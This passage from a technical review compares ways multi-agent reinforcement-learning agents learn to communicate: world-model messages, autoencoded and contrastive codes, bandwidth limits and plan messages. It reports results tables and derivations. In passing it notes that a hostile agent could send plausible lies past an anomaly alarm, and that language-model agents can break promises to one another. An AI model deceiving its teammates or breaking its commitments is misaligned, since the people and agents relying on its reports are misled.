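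With 5 trains, MAMBA performed well after 300,000 steps, while the baseline was still improving. With 10 trains, MAMBA was still well ahead after a million steps, but its advantage in learning speed was smaller. With 15 trains, it learned more slowly than the baseline but performed comparably by 1.5 million steps. The researchers suggest that a busier rail network is harder to model, and that the baseline may find raw observations easier to learn from than MAMBA's noisier latent states. The result weakens the paper's claim that the method scales gracefully with the number of agents.

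### Why these results say little about the kind of message

MAMBA's wins over CommNet and G2A don't show that descriptive messages are better than reward-trained ones, because MAMBA also has a world model, practises on imagined experience, and uses a different learning algorithm and network. Any of these could explain its lead. MAPPO, which has no messages, beat both CommNet and G2A on 11 of the 12 maps where any baseline scored above zero. With so little experience, a reward-trained channel seems to have hurt more than it helped, and Egorov and Shpilman suggest that learning to use the channel slowed those methods down.

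A fairer test would leave the rest of MAMBA unchanged and either remove the messages or train them on reward. The paper's appendix includes neither test. Its ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover only the 5-train version of Flatland, with three runs each. Performance fell greatly without the term that recovers the agent's last action. It also fell greatly when the attention block's dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) was changed. Two other components made little difference.

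Venugopal, Milani and colleagues (2023) came closer to the missing test in *MABL*, which compared MAMBA with agents that each had a separate DreamerV2 world model and sent no messages. Both systems used PPO and the same amount of imagined experience. They also tested their own system, MABL, whose world model learns from all the agents' observations during training but needs only an agent's own observation when that agent acts. The StarCraft figures are win rates in per cent, and the Flatland figures are rewards.

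| Task | MAMBA | Separate models, no messages | MABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s vs 1sc | 94 | 37 | 92 |
| StarCraft, 3s vs 4z | 24 | 4 | 83 |
| StarCraft, 3s vs 5z | 2 | 14 | 31 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 31 | 5 | 52 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z vs 3s6z | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Flatland, 5 trains | 29 | 40 | 51 |
| Flatland, 10 trains | 29 | 22 | 31 |

MAMBA did better than the separate models on four of the five StarCraft maps, but worse on the small rail network with 5 trains. Each average comes from three runs, and MAMBA's scores often varied by about as much as their average, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. Venugopal and colleagues suggest that each train on the small rail network can already see enough to act well.

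MABL's results cast more doubt on the idea that MAMBA's messages explain its success. MABL matched or beat MAMBA on nearly every task without any messages during play. Much of the benefit of sharing information may therefore come during training, when it helps an agent learn what its own observations imply about the rest of the situation.

The two groups also disagree about whether MAMBA's agents act independently. Venugopal and colleagues classify it as centralised, because no agent can compute its latent state without input from the others. Egorov and Shpilman call it decentralised, because each agent runs its own copy of the model and makes its own decisions. Both descriptions fit, but in practice the dependence means that a MAMBA agent's model loses part of its input if the channel fails.

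### CoDreamer: one channel for the model and one for the policy

*CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) gives agents both kinds of message. It adds two channels to DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. The first connects the agents' world models and is trained only to improve their predictions. The second connects the policies and the networks that estimate future reward, and is trained to raise reward. Both channels use graph neural networks, which let each agent combine information from the agents within range. Toledo and Prorok switched off one channel at a time to compare the two kinds of message within the same system.

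The researchers first used a guessing game designed to make communication necessary. Each of four agents sees a private number between 0 and 1 and has to guess a target that depends 30% on its own number and 70% on the average of its neighbours' numbers. Agents with both channels played almost perfectly. Agents with only the world-model channel did much better than agents with no channel, but those with only the policy channel did worse than agents with none. According to the researchers, a world model without a channel can't predict rewards that depend on hidden numbers, so the policies practise on wrong imagined experience, which messages between policies can't correct.

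The results differed on other tasks. On three simulated robot tasks, such as moving as a flock and steering a shared load, neither channel alone clearly improved on no communication, and the world-model channel alone lowered the average score. Agents with both channels did better than agents with either one, but their lead over agents that didn't communicate was small enough to be due to chance. On four video-game tasks from the Melting Pot collection, each channel helped on its own. Agents with only the world-model channel scored almost as well as agents with both, and it was unclear whether adding the policy channel made any difference.

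These experiments compare message types more directly than MAMBA's do, although with only four runs per task. They suggest that descriptive messages matter most when an agent's future depends heavily on things only other agents can see. They can't show what happens when interests conflict, because Toledo and Prorok replaced the individual rewards in the Melting Pot games with a shared total. Like MAMBA's messages, CoDreamer's world-model channel isn't independent of reward, because the models use it to predict reward, among other things.

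### Sharing experience over a limited channel

In *Efficient Information Sharing for Training Decentralized Multi-Agent World Models* (Zeng and Zhang, 2025), the agents communicate only during training. Each agent has its own world model and policy, and the bandwidth limit applies to the experience it shares with the others. In one version, agents share real experience to train their world models. In the other, they share imagined rollouts to train their policies.

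An agent shares the experience that its own networks handle worst. For real experience, it computes four prediction errors, puts them on a common scale and takes the largest, $L$. It shares the experience if

$$L\ge\mu+c\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $L$ over recent experience. The constant $c$ sets the fraction shared. If the errors follow a bell curve, sharing 5% requires $c\approx1.64$. For imagined rollouts, the test uses the error in the agent's estimate of future reward.

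On two StarCraft maps, the agents did best when they shared about 1% or 5% of their experience, and sharing all of it did not necessarily help more. Zeng and Zhang think that unselective sharing adds redundant material. Combining the two versions brought no clear extra gain on 2s vs 1sc, perhaps because either kind of shared experience was already enough. No network has learned to encode the experience for a listener, so reward can affect only which experiences the agent passes on.

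In *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) kept the pooling of information that Zeng and Zhang tried to reduce. Each agent's model predicts its own local future, while a central network combines information from the whole team. The system learned faster on StarCraft than earlier model-based methods and performed better overall.

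### Successors from 2025 and 2026

MAMBA trains a joint model for agents that have a common goal. Later systems relax both conditions. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) starts from a joint model of two agents and divides it so that each agent can be trained separately. As Takayama and colleagues point out, its agents learn to act by copying expert demonstrations. In their own system, Dreamer-CPC, the agents learn by reinforcement and each pursues its own reward. Training never passes a listener's errors back to the sender, so reward cannot influence the messages indirectly, as it can in MAMBA. Dreamer-CPC also computes its messages from both the memory and the latent state, so a message can include what the sender remembers.

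Its messages are much smaller than MAMBA's. The researchers tried a single symbol with 20 possible values, which carries about 4.3 bits, and four symbols with 5 values each, which together carry about 9.3 bits. In one task, an unrewarded agent sees which of 16 squares hides a reward, and its partner has to go there and dig. The single symbol has enough capacity to identify the square, which takes only 4 bits, but the agents did not learn a good code with it. Their typical return was 19.7, compared with 39.9 with the four smaller symbols, 0.5 without messages, and 53.6 when they shared their observations directly.

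In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) removed reward's influence on the message completely. They trained an image encoder to predict the code of the next camera frame from the current frame and the robot's action. They froze the encoder before training any policy, so reward could not affect it, even through reward prediction.

The task closely resembles the scout and driver. A stationary robot can see which of two corridors contains a hazard, and a second robot has to choose a corridor without seeing the hazard. The second robot learns how to use the messages from task reward alone. The researchers varied only the content of the message. With the encoder's code, the second robot chose the clear corridor 99.7% of the time, compared with 49.6% with an empty message and 98.8% with a hand-written bit naming the blocked corridor. Sending the full camera image, which is 186 times larger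 than the code, gave only 81.9%, because one of three runs never rose above chance. When the researchers swapped in messages from other episodes, the trained robot's accuracy fell to chance, so it was using the content of the messages.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a listener can learn to use a message trained without reward. But it did not include reward-trained messages, so it can't show which kind is better. The listener also needed only one bit of information.

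The researchers also found that a ready-made message is not always enough. In an earlier version, the second robot steered by setting its speed and direction ten times a second, and even the hand-written bit failed. Reaching the other corridor required an average sideways command of about 0.83 over 30 steps. The robot's random exploration had a standard deviation of 0.601 per step, so its average over 30 steps had a standard deviation of $0.601/\sqrt{30}\approx0.11$. Trying the other corridor by chance would have required a deviation 7.6 times that size. The robot never tried it in a test of 128 episodes with close to the same per-step randomness.

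Wang and colleagues solved the problem by having the robot pick a corridor once per episode and leaving the steering to a separate, already trained controller. Fixing the code in advance solves the sender's half of the joint exploration problem, but the listener still has to try different actions to learn what the messages are useful for.

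## Messages trained to reconstruct what the sender sees

A fair comparison of the two training signals changes only how the agents learn their messages, keeping the agents and the game the same. Lin and colleagues did this in 2021 on games where agents see pictures and have more to describe than a message can hold. Yoshida and Taniguchi later did it on a task with a single hidden fact.

### The autoencoder as speaker

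Each agent in their system both speaks and listens. At every step, an image encoder turns the picture the agent sees into 128 numbers, $\phi(o)$. A second, smaller network compresses those numbers into a message $m$ of ten symbols, and a decoder tries to recover the 128 numbers from the message. Training lowers the error

$$L=\lVert\phi(o)-\hat\phi(m)\rVert^2.$$

Each symbol has two possible values, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible messages. When a number is rounded to one of two values (quantisation), a small change in the number usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the encoder can't learn from the decoder's errors. Lin and colleagues use a standard workaround called a straight-through estimator. The network sends the rounded value, but training computes the correction as if there had been no rounding.

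The listening half of the agent combines the messages from the previous step with the agent's own image features and chooses an action. A policy gradient trains it on the task reward, so it learns by trial and error what each message is useful for. Agents cannot access each other's networks, and each develops its own code. Two agents may therefore use different symbols for the same sight, and a listener has to learn both codes.

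### Three games

In the image game, two agents each see a photograph from one of ten classes. They exchange messages for five steps, and then each names the class of the other's photograph. A correct answer earns half a point, so the average reward is roughly the share of correct answers. Guessing earns about 0.1.

In the two-doors game, both agents earn a reward of 1 if they open a red door before a blue one. If either opens the blue door first, the episode ends with no reward. Each agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it, so it helps to hear that the red door is open. However, one agent can also open both doors alone.

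In the goal search, three agents look for a goal square on a 15 by 15 grid with 25 obstacles. They always find it eventually, so Lin and colleagues counted the steps until all three had arrived. The figures below are averages over ten runs. The "added biases" are the signalling and listening terms from Eccles and colleagues.

| Messages | Image game, reward | Two doors, reward | Goal search, steps |
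|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Reward-trained | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward-trained with added biases | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoded | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Autoencoded messages did best in every game. In the goal search, they beat both reward-trained messages and no messages by more than the margin of error. The difference between reward-trained messages and no messages was within that margin.

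The agents also seem to have used the messages they received. Once the red door was open, the actions of the agent that later opened the blue door became much more predictable, while agents without the autoencoder kept acting randomly. Training the autoencoder may also have helped by improving the image features on which the agents based their own actions. Better features can't explain the results of the image game, where an agent can learn about the other's photograph only through messages.

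Even so, agents with autoencoded messages named only about a third of the photographs correctly. The messages were probably large enough, since picking one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits and each message had ten bits. When Lin and colleagues let agents send the full, unrounded hidden state of their policy network, the average reward was almost the same, at 0.346. The image features or the listener's learning must have limited accuracy.

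The same test gave 0.912 on the two doors and 111.1 steps in the goal search, close to the autoencoder's results. Reducing the hidden state to ten symbols lowered performance in all three games, to between 0.71 and 0.74 on the doors. Training on reward had shaped the hidden states to help the sender choose its own actions, and they worked well as messages only when the channel could carry them in full.

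### Matching messages across agents

An autoencoder learns from one agent's observations at a time. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, used the relationship between different agents' messages instead. For a message $m$, let $H$ be the other messages that any agent sent within a few steps of it in the same episode, and let $K$ be all the other messages in the training batch, including those from other episodes. The loss for $m$ is

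$$L(m)=-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\log\frac{\exp(m\cdot h/\eta)}{\sum_{k\in K}\exp(m\cdot k/\eta)}.$$

Messages are vectors of real numbers, and the dot product $m\cdot h$ is larger when two messages are more alike. The constant $\eta$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar messages. Lowering the loss makes messages about the same few moments resemble each other and differ from messages sent in other episodes. The method needs no decoder, and it doesn't use reward to train the part of the network that produces the message.

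Agents with contrastive messages did better than agents with autoencoded messages on three tasks, most clearly on a harder goal search in which each agent saw only 3 by 3 squares. They also sent more similar messages when Lo and colleagues gave every agent in that search the same observations. The similarity averaged 0.92, compared with 0.85 for autoencoders and 0.50 for DIAL, on a scale where 1 means that the messages point in the same direction. A separate network given a contrastive message identified which of five regions held the goal 91% of the time, compared with 76% for autoencoded messages and 68% for DIAL's.

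The lead on location makes sense, because an agent sees the goal relative to itself, and an autoencoder can reproduce that view without working out where on the map the goal is. Agents in different places share the map, and matching their messages favours what they share. By the same reasoning, the method should be poor at conveying a detail that only one agent sees, and only briefly, because that detail doesn't help match its message to any other. Lo and colleagues also found that existing methods did poorly when agents had to communicate with partners they hadn't trained with, even when the agents shared a style of code.

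### Adding reward to a descriptive code

Lin and colleagues tested whether reward would improve a descriptive code. They added a second policy network, which took in the autoencoded representation and learned from reward what to send. Performance fell in the image game and the two-doors game and stayed about the same in the goal search.

Their explanation is that the reward for a message has little connection with what the sender sees, so the reward signal pulls the networks in conflicting directions and adds to the noise. The extra network could in principle have learned to pass the autoencoded message on unchanged. But it starts out sending something else, so speaker and listener again have to discover a code together, which is the joint exploration problem the autoencoder had removed. Lin and colleagues tried training for up to a million iterations, compared with the roughly 150,000 the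 plain autoencoder had needed to solve the two-doors game. They also tried alternately freezing the autoencoder and the reward-trained part while the other learned. Neither worked, and they left the problem open.

Lo and colleagues repeated the test with DIAL, which passes the listener's errors back to the sender. Adding it to autoencoded or contrastive messages generally made results worse, except in the goal search, where results were similar. But Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026) reran these combinations in *SCALE-COMM* and found that reward helped in the goal search, cutting it from about 175 steps to 140 with contrastive messages and from about 215 to 200 with autoencoded ones. So the harm that Lin and colleagues saw is not a general rule, and the goal search is the only one of their games in which it never appeared.

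Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, instead began with reward-trained messages and added a loss for predicting an agent's next observation from its earlier observations and messages. Their system did well on every task they tried, while CommNet and TarMAC succeeded on some and failed on others. It still learned, with some loss of performance, when the researchers compressed its ten-number messages by up to 80%. Combining the two training signals may have worked better here than in Lin and Lo's system because these agents train together and share one network, while Lin and Lo's learn separately.

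### A code learned before any task

A code trained on reward suits one task, but robots in a warehouse or a home have many. Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, trained a code once for each environment and then reused it across tasks. They collected observations for a million steps without any reward. The agents acted at random in video-game environments, while in a robot simulator the researchers drew random values from the range of possible observations. They then trained a set autoencoder on this data. It compresses the observations of any number of agents, in any order, into one vector of fixed length and then rebuilds the whole set.

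They then froze the autoencoder and trained policies on particular tasks. At each step, agents receive each other's observations, and each agent's copy of the encoder turns them into a fixed-length vector that its policy uses as input. The autoencoder summarises messages after they arrive, so it does not save bandwidth, whereas Lin and colleagues' autoencoder shortens messages before agents send them.

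Jayalath and colleagues also derived a limit on what an imperfect summary can cost. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $\hat s=s+\epsilon$ the state recovered from the summary, and $V$ the future reward the policy can expect from a state. Suppose $V$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than $K$ times that amount. Then

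$$|V(s)-V(\hat s)|\le K\,|\epsilon|.$$

The bound on lost value is therefore proportional to the reconstruction error. The proof also assumes that the policy is Lipschitz continuous and that the agents' observations together determine the state.

The smoothness assumption is demanding. If a small change in the state separates a clear road from a blocked one, the value changes abruptly, $K$ has to be very large, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. The inequality also compares the values of two states, which isn't quite the same as the reward an agent loses by acting in one state as if it were in the other. Finally, it accounts only for the size of an error, so a mistake about the sheep on the hill counts as much as an equally large one about the road.

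In each of three tests, the researchers compared the frozen code against both no communication and the same encoder trained by reward on a different task in the same environment.

- In Circuit, two cooks worked their way around a ring-shaped kitchen. The reward-trained code came from a cramped kitchen.
- In Discovery, four robots searched for targets, and two of them had to be near a target for it to count. The reward-trained code came from a flocking task.
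- In Pursuit-Evasion, robots with limited vision chased a target that tried to escape. The reward-trained code came from Discovery.

The frozen autoencoder did best in all three. The reused reward-trained code barely improved on its starting reward in Circuit and failed to learn anything useful in Discovery. In Pursuit-Evasion it seemed to do better than no communication but soon stopped improving. The reused code had also received more training than the autoencoder, at 6.4 or 12 million steps. These results show that a code trained for one reward can be of little use for another, but not how the autoencoder would compare with a code trained by reward on the new task itself. In a further test, an autoencoder trained on groups of one to three robots still helped teams of ten, though less than it helped smaller teams.

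### An alarm for unusual reports

An autoencoder rebuilds familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones, so a high error can serve as an alarm. Jayalath and colleagues set the threshold at the average error during pre-training plus three standard deviations. The error exceeded this threshold when there were more agents than in pre-training and when the researchers replaced one cook's observations with random noise. They suggest that robots could use the alarm to stop safely if people entered their work area or a hostile agent joined the network.

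A hostile agent would set off the alarm by sending noise but not by telling a plausible lie, because the reconstruction error measures how familiar a report is, not whether it is true. Suppose the scout reports that the left road is clear when only the right one is. "Left is clear" was a true report on half the days in training, so the autoencoder reconstructs it as accurately as it would the true report.

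The alarm might detect a lie that contradicts other agents' reports, provided such contradictions were rare in pre-training. They probably weren't rare in the robot simulator, because random draws from the range of possible observations can easily produce reports that can't all be true. An honest scout might well set off the alarm by reporting the first landslide anyone had seen.

### Where reward still gets in

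Lin and colleagues' autoencoder shares its image encoder with the policy, so reward can influence what the messages describe. If sheep never affect what an agent should do, the encoder can drop them from its features, and the autoencoder then can't describe them. This may be part of why ten symbols were enough. But sharing the encoder helps only when sender and listener need the same information. A scout that never travels doesn't need information about the road to choose its own actions, so its own reward doesn't train the encoder to keep the road among its features.

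Reward also influences a code through the observations on which the code trains. Yoshida and Taniguchi stop reward from adjusting the message module directly, but the module learns while the agents are pursuing reward, so it trains most on the situations that this pursuit leads them into. Jayalath and colleagues prevent both kinds of influence by collecting data through random exploration, training the code on it, and then freezing the code. However, random exploration seldom reaches rare situations, so the code may describe them badly. Jayalath and colleagues suggest collecting the data with agents that seek out novelty.

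### Four facts and one bit

The main objection to reconstruction is that it fills a limited channel with whatever the sender sees, whether or not the listener needs it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents indiscriminately describe what they see, and that this may fail when agents need to be selective.

Suppose a scene consists of four independent facts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The listener has to guess the first fact, the other three don't matter, and the channel carries one bit. If the sender transmits one of the facts, the decoder rebuilds that fact perfectly. For each of the others its best guess is $\tfrac12$, with a squared error of $\tfrac14$. The total error is

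$$0+3\times\tfrac14=\tfrac34,$$

whichever fact the sender transmits. Reconstruction training therefore has no reason to favour the first fact over the others, and chance decides. The listener is always right if the sender describes the first fact and right half the time otherwise, so on average it is right with probability

$$\tfrac14\times1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=0.625.$$

An ideal reward-trained sender always transmits the first fact, and the listener is right 100% of the time.

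Better reconstruction can even make the listener worse off. Suppose the sender instead picks three facts at random, keeps the same three throughout, and always reports their majority value. The symbol matches each of those facts three quarters of the time, which leaves a squared error of $\tfrac3{16}$ for each. Adding $\tfrac14$ for the fourth fact gives a total of $\tfrac{13}{16}$, which is worse than $\tfrac34$. Yet the listener is now right about 69% of the time on average ($\tfrac34\times\tfrac34+\tfrac14\times\tfrac12$).

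The 62.5% figure applies when all four facts are equally prominent. Training on squared error favours describing the fact that changes the image most. If one of the irrelevant facts takes up more of the image than the rest, the sender will always describe that one, and the listener will do no better than guessing. If the important fact is the most prominent, training on reconstruction works as well as training on reward.

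A wider channel weakens the objection. When a sender copies $k$ of $n$ equally prominent facts, chosen at random, the listener is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{k}{2n}$. If the message has room for all four facts, the listener is always right and the two training signals perform equally well. The listener's accuracy falls to 50.5% when the message has one bit for a hundred facts.

This comparison assumes an ideal reward-trained sender, but real ones often fail to establish any code. If reward training finds the ideal code in a fraction $p$ of runs and leaves the listener guessing in the rest, the listener is right $\tfrac12+\tfrac p2$ of the time on average, which exceeds 62.5% only if $p$ is above one quarter. In Eccles and colleagues' digit-adding test, $p$ was 0 with reward alone and 1 with both of their extra terms, so the better training signal can depend on how well the designer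 handles the exploration problem.

Network design can also make a narrow channel look more harmful than it is. In CommNet and several later systems, one vector serves both as the message and as the policy's own summary of the situation, so shrinking the message also impairs the sender's own decisions. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, gave reward-trained messages a separate pathway and found that performance dropped only slightly as bandwidth shrank. To compare systems fairly, they hold each one to the same budget $\beta$:

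$$\sigma\times k\times d\le\beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that receives an agent's messages, $k$ is the number of rounds of messages per step, and $d$ is how many numbers a message contains.

### Choosing what to describe

A designer who knows how good each action would be in every situation can work out which facts are relevant. *RGMComm* (2023) builds message labels from these action values, aiming to minimise the reward lost compared with agents that see everything. The four-fact scene has sixteen versions, but only one difference between them affects the value of the listener's guess, so two labels are enough.

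Agents usually have to estimate these values while they learn. Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, make the bandwidth objection directly and train messages to raise

$$\Delta Q_j(m_i)=\max_a Q_j(o_j,m_i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o_j,\varnothing,a).$$

This is the difference between the best result listener $j$ expects after hearing message $m_i$ and the best it expects after hearing nothing. In the four-fact scene, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess, describing the first fact is worth $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ and describing any other fact is worth nothing. Amoh and colleagues report rewards four to six times higher on a healthcare task and a 13% improvement in StarCraft win rates.

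The measure relies on the listener's own estimate, so a message that makes the listener too optimistic also scores well until the estimate is corrected. A useful message with bad news can score lower than no message. Training an autoencoder doesn't reward messages for making the listener optimistic.

Other researchers limit how much information a message can carry and let the task determine what to keep, an approach known as an information bottleneck. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combined it with discrete messages and a learned switch for staying silent, and reduced bandwidth by 71.4%. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an adjustable penalty on the information in each message, because simply projecting an observation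 onto a shorter vector discards relevant and irrelevant information alike. For channels whose capacity changes, *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) trains agents to put the most relevant information first, so that it survives when the channel cuts off the end of the message.

Irrelevant content in messages may make agents play worse even when there is room for it. Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, took trained StarCraft agents and set random parts of the listener's summary of its messages to zero. Some of the altered summaries led to better play than the intact ones, but this is only suggestive, because with many random trials a few would beat the original by luck. To address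 the problem, they have the listener learn which parts of the summary matter for its decisions, so the sender can still describe everything.

*Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of what to send from the wording of the message. Its simulated search-and-rescue agents losslessly encode their sensor detections as fixed-format records. A basic record takes 34 bits, while a status report in English takes about 1,480. An agent sends a record only if its estimated value to the team outweighs the resources needed to deliver it. A coordinator broadcasts what the team already knows so that agents don't repeat it.

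Choosing which records to send by their estimated task value met the same mission targets as carefully tuned regular reporting while using the radio channel 1.2 to 8.5 times less. The savings generally held even when the value estimates were typically off by a factor of seven, but in the search task they disappeared when the estimates ignored what the records contained. Because task value decides only which records an agent sends, it can't distort their contents, although a sender whose interests differ from the team's could still mislead the team by withholding records.

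## Messages about plans and predictions, which mix the two kinds

An agent can also tell its teammates what it is about to do. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare such messages to a car's turn signal, which shows where the driver means to go rather than what the driver sees. A plan message resembles a representational one because it predicts something a listener can later observe. But it predicts the sender's own behaviour, which depends on the sender's goal.

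Messages taken from a world model usually don't convey what the sender will do next. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), as in MAMBA, agents send their latest latent state and previous action, so listeners learn only what their teammates did and believe.

### Sending an imagined trajectory

Each agent in Kim and colleagues' system has two predictors. One guesses the other agents' actions $\hat a^{\text{others}}_t$, and the other uses that guess to predict the agent's next observation:

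$$\hat o_{t+1}=o_t+f(o_t,a_t,\hat a^{\text{others}}_t).$$

The agent feeds the predicted observation into its policy to get its next action, and repeats the process until it has a trajectory of five steps, including the present one. An attention module then weights the steps and combines them into a message of three or five numbers. Prediction errors train the predictors that generate the trajectory, while task reward trains the attention weights that determine which parts of it the agent sends.

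The balance between report and plan changed with how much the agents could see. In a game where three predators hunted prey and could all see each other, the present step received 33% of the weight and the most distant step 20%, more than any step in between. When the predators could see only nearby teammates, the weight on the most distant step fell to 14%, and the weight on the step right after the present one rose from 18% to 22%.

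Kim and colleagues gave every learned-message method the same message size and ran each ten times. Plan messages did better than DIAL, TarMAC and the other baselines. When four predators had to hunt in pairs, only plan messages did better than no messages at all. Agents that imagined trajectories without sending them did worse than agents that sent them, so imagining trajectories alone does not explain the gain.

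### A larger advantage from a less fair comparison

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) reports a much larger advantage. Two agents on a square grid must occupy different goals within 200 steps, and each sees other objects only within two squares. The pair earns 1 for success and loses 0.01 per step, plus 0.1 if both agents stop on the same goal. One system learns a one-bit message directly from reward. In the other, each agent uses its policy and a small world model to simulate three steps ahead, then compresses the result into eight symbols, each with eight possible values.

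| System | Bits per message | Success, 10 × 10 grid | Success, 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned directly | 1 | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Imagined plan | 24 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The comparison isn't fair, because the plan messages are 24 times larger and come from a network with more layers. Larger messages alone probably would not have made the simpler system work. When Hill and colleagues enlarged its messages, it reliably reached even 1% success only when the message was a single symbol with two or three possible values. It also failed when each agent could see only its teammate's goal, so that success required communication. But they didn't test a system that had the larger network and 24-bit messages without the imagined steps, and they report no repeated runs or error bars.

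The agents without messages are a weak baseline. Two agents moving at random on a 10 × 10 grid would occupy both goals at once on about 2 steps in 10,000, so they would succeed up to 4% of the time over 200 steps. The trained agents' score of 0.0% suggests that training failed, not just that the task requires communication. On a 6 × 6 grid, agents with one-bit messages succeeded 31.9% of the time, and 30.3% when the researchers replaced every message with 0, so most of their success depended little on the messages' content.

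Calling the planning module a world model is also problematic. Hill and colleagues describe it as learning how the grid behaves, but they train it only on reward, without comparing its imagined states with what happens next. Its messages are therefore goal-directed, even though the network that produces them is built like a planner. The experiment shows that this design can solve the task, but not that predictive messages are better than reward-trained ones. Kim and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, since their predictors do learn to predict.

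### When the sender changes its plan

Suppose two drivers can each take either of two roads. The left road is wide enough for both but slow when they share it, and the right road is fast but too narrow for two. Both drivers plan to go left and announce it at the same time. Each then switches to the right road to avoid the other, and they get stuck. Both messages matched the senders' plans at first, but became false when each driver reacted to the other's.

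*Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* (2021) calls this a "deceptive intention message", although neither sender gains from it. Let $\tilde u_1=\pi(o_1)$ and $\tilde u_2=\pi(o_2)$ be the original plans. After exchanging them, the agents choose

$$u_1=\pi(o_1,\tilde u_2),\qquad u_2=\pi(o_2,\tilde u_1).$$

They would have done better to keep their plans whenever $Q(u_1,u_2)<Q(\tilde u_1,\tilde u_2)$, where $Q$ is the team's expected reward.

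Agents can also coordinate by changing their plans. In one of Kim and colleagues' episodes, two predators both planned to move left. After they exchanged messages, one kept its plan and the other headed for prey near the centre. The earlier message from the predator that changed its plan was now false, but the team benefited because only one of them had changed course. The method does not guarantee that only one agent will change.

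In one solution, a leader chooses without hearing the follower's plan, and the follower adapts. *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends this to larger teams. Agents first share summaries of their observations. Each then uses a world model to estimate how well the team would do if that agent chose first, and the agent with the highest estimate goes first. The team settles the remaining order in the same way. Each agent sends its actual choice to those that have yet to choose. Once all the agents have chosen, they act at the same time.

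This method did best on three simulated movement tasks, while Kim and colleagues' method did worst of those that used messages. Ding and colleagues attribute that poor result to inaccurate predictions, caused by agents reacting to each other's plans, though the two systems also differ in other ways. Choosing the order at each step worked better than using a fixed or random order, but the agents need several rounds of messages before they can act. An announced choice is reliable here because the software always carries it out. Self-interested agents could announce one action and take another, just as language-model agents can break promises to each other.

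A sender can also share a less definite plan. In *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* (2023), each agent samples several possible routes from its policy, fits a bell curve to its future positions, and sends the curve's mean and spread. It updates this message often, and a small change of route may still fall within the range it sent. However, each agent samples routes as if its teammates were standing still, so the spread doesn't account for changes that their movements might cause.

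### A world model in the listener

Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, put the predictive model in the listener instead. They object that when messages go directly into the listener's policy, the speaker can turn them into commands. They want a listener told about a distant object to act as if it could see the object, assuming the speaker is as reliable as the listener's own perception.

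Their listener compresses its current view into a code $z_t$. When a message $m_t$ arrives, it combines the two into a belief $\beta$, which it keeps in memory until another message arrives. Training adjusts the belief to predict the codes of everything the listener sees later in the episode:

$$P(z_{t+1},\dots,z_T\mid m_t,z_t).$$

The policy chooses actions based on the belief and the current view. A message's meaning to the listener therefore comes from what the listener tends to see after hearing it.

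This also let the researchers view the belief as an image, by passing it through the decoder that the listener already has for turning codes back into images. The images showed a blurred version of the path that the listener expected to see. The researchers also kept one message fixed and decoded the belief at different stages of training. Early images showed only the general layout of the map, and later ones also showed a flag in the right-hand corridor.

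In the test game, the speaker sees the whole map, while the listener sees only one square in each direction. The listener has time to search just one of two corridors for a flag, so without useful messages it succeeds half the time. The researchers also trained the speaker to send varied messages from which a decoder could rebuild the speaker's view of the map, much like an autoencoder. Without this training, the baseline agents failed even at a simpler game in which the listener only had to guess where the flag was.

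On a short map, the listener with a world model performed about as well as a simpler baseline. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky report that the world model helped more over longer distances, but performance fell sharply there. They ran each experiment at least three times.

The images don't prove that a message is a description. If "go left" makes the listener go left, the listener will see the left corridor, and training will teach it to predict that corridor when it hears the message. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between a command and a report matters little in games this simple.

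The method also assumes that objects don't move and that the speaker is trustworthy. A speaker that started lying after the listener had learned the code could make the listener predict a flag that wasn't there. A listener that kept training could gradually correct its predictions by checking the location, but only after the lie had affected its actions.

### Symbols settled by mutual prediction

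The agents in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, by Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, develop a shared code without a central trainer. The method builds on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. Collective predictive coding applies this idea to groups, treating a shared symbol as something that helps explain every member's observations, even though no member sees them all.

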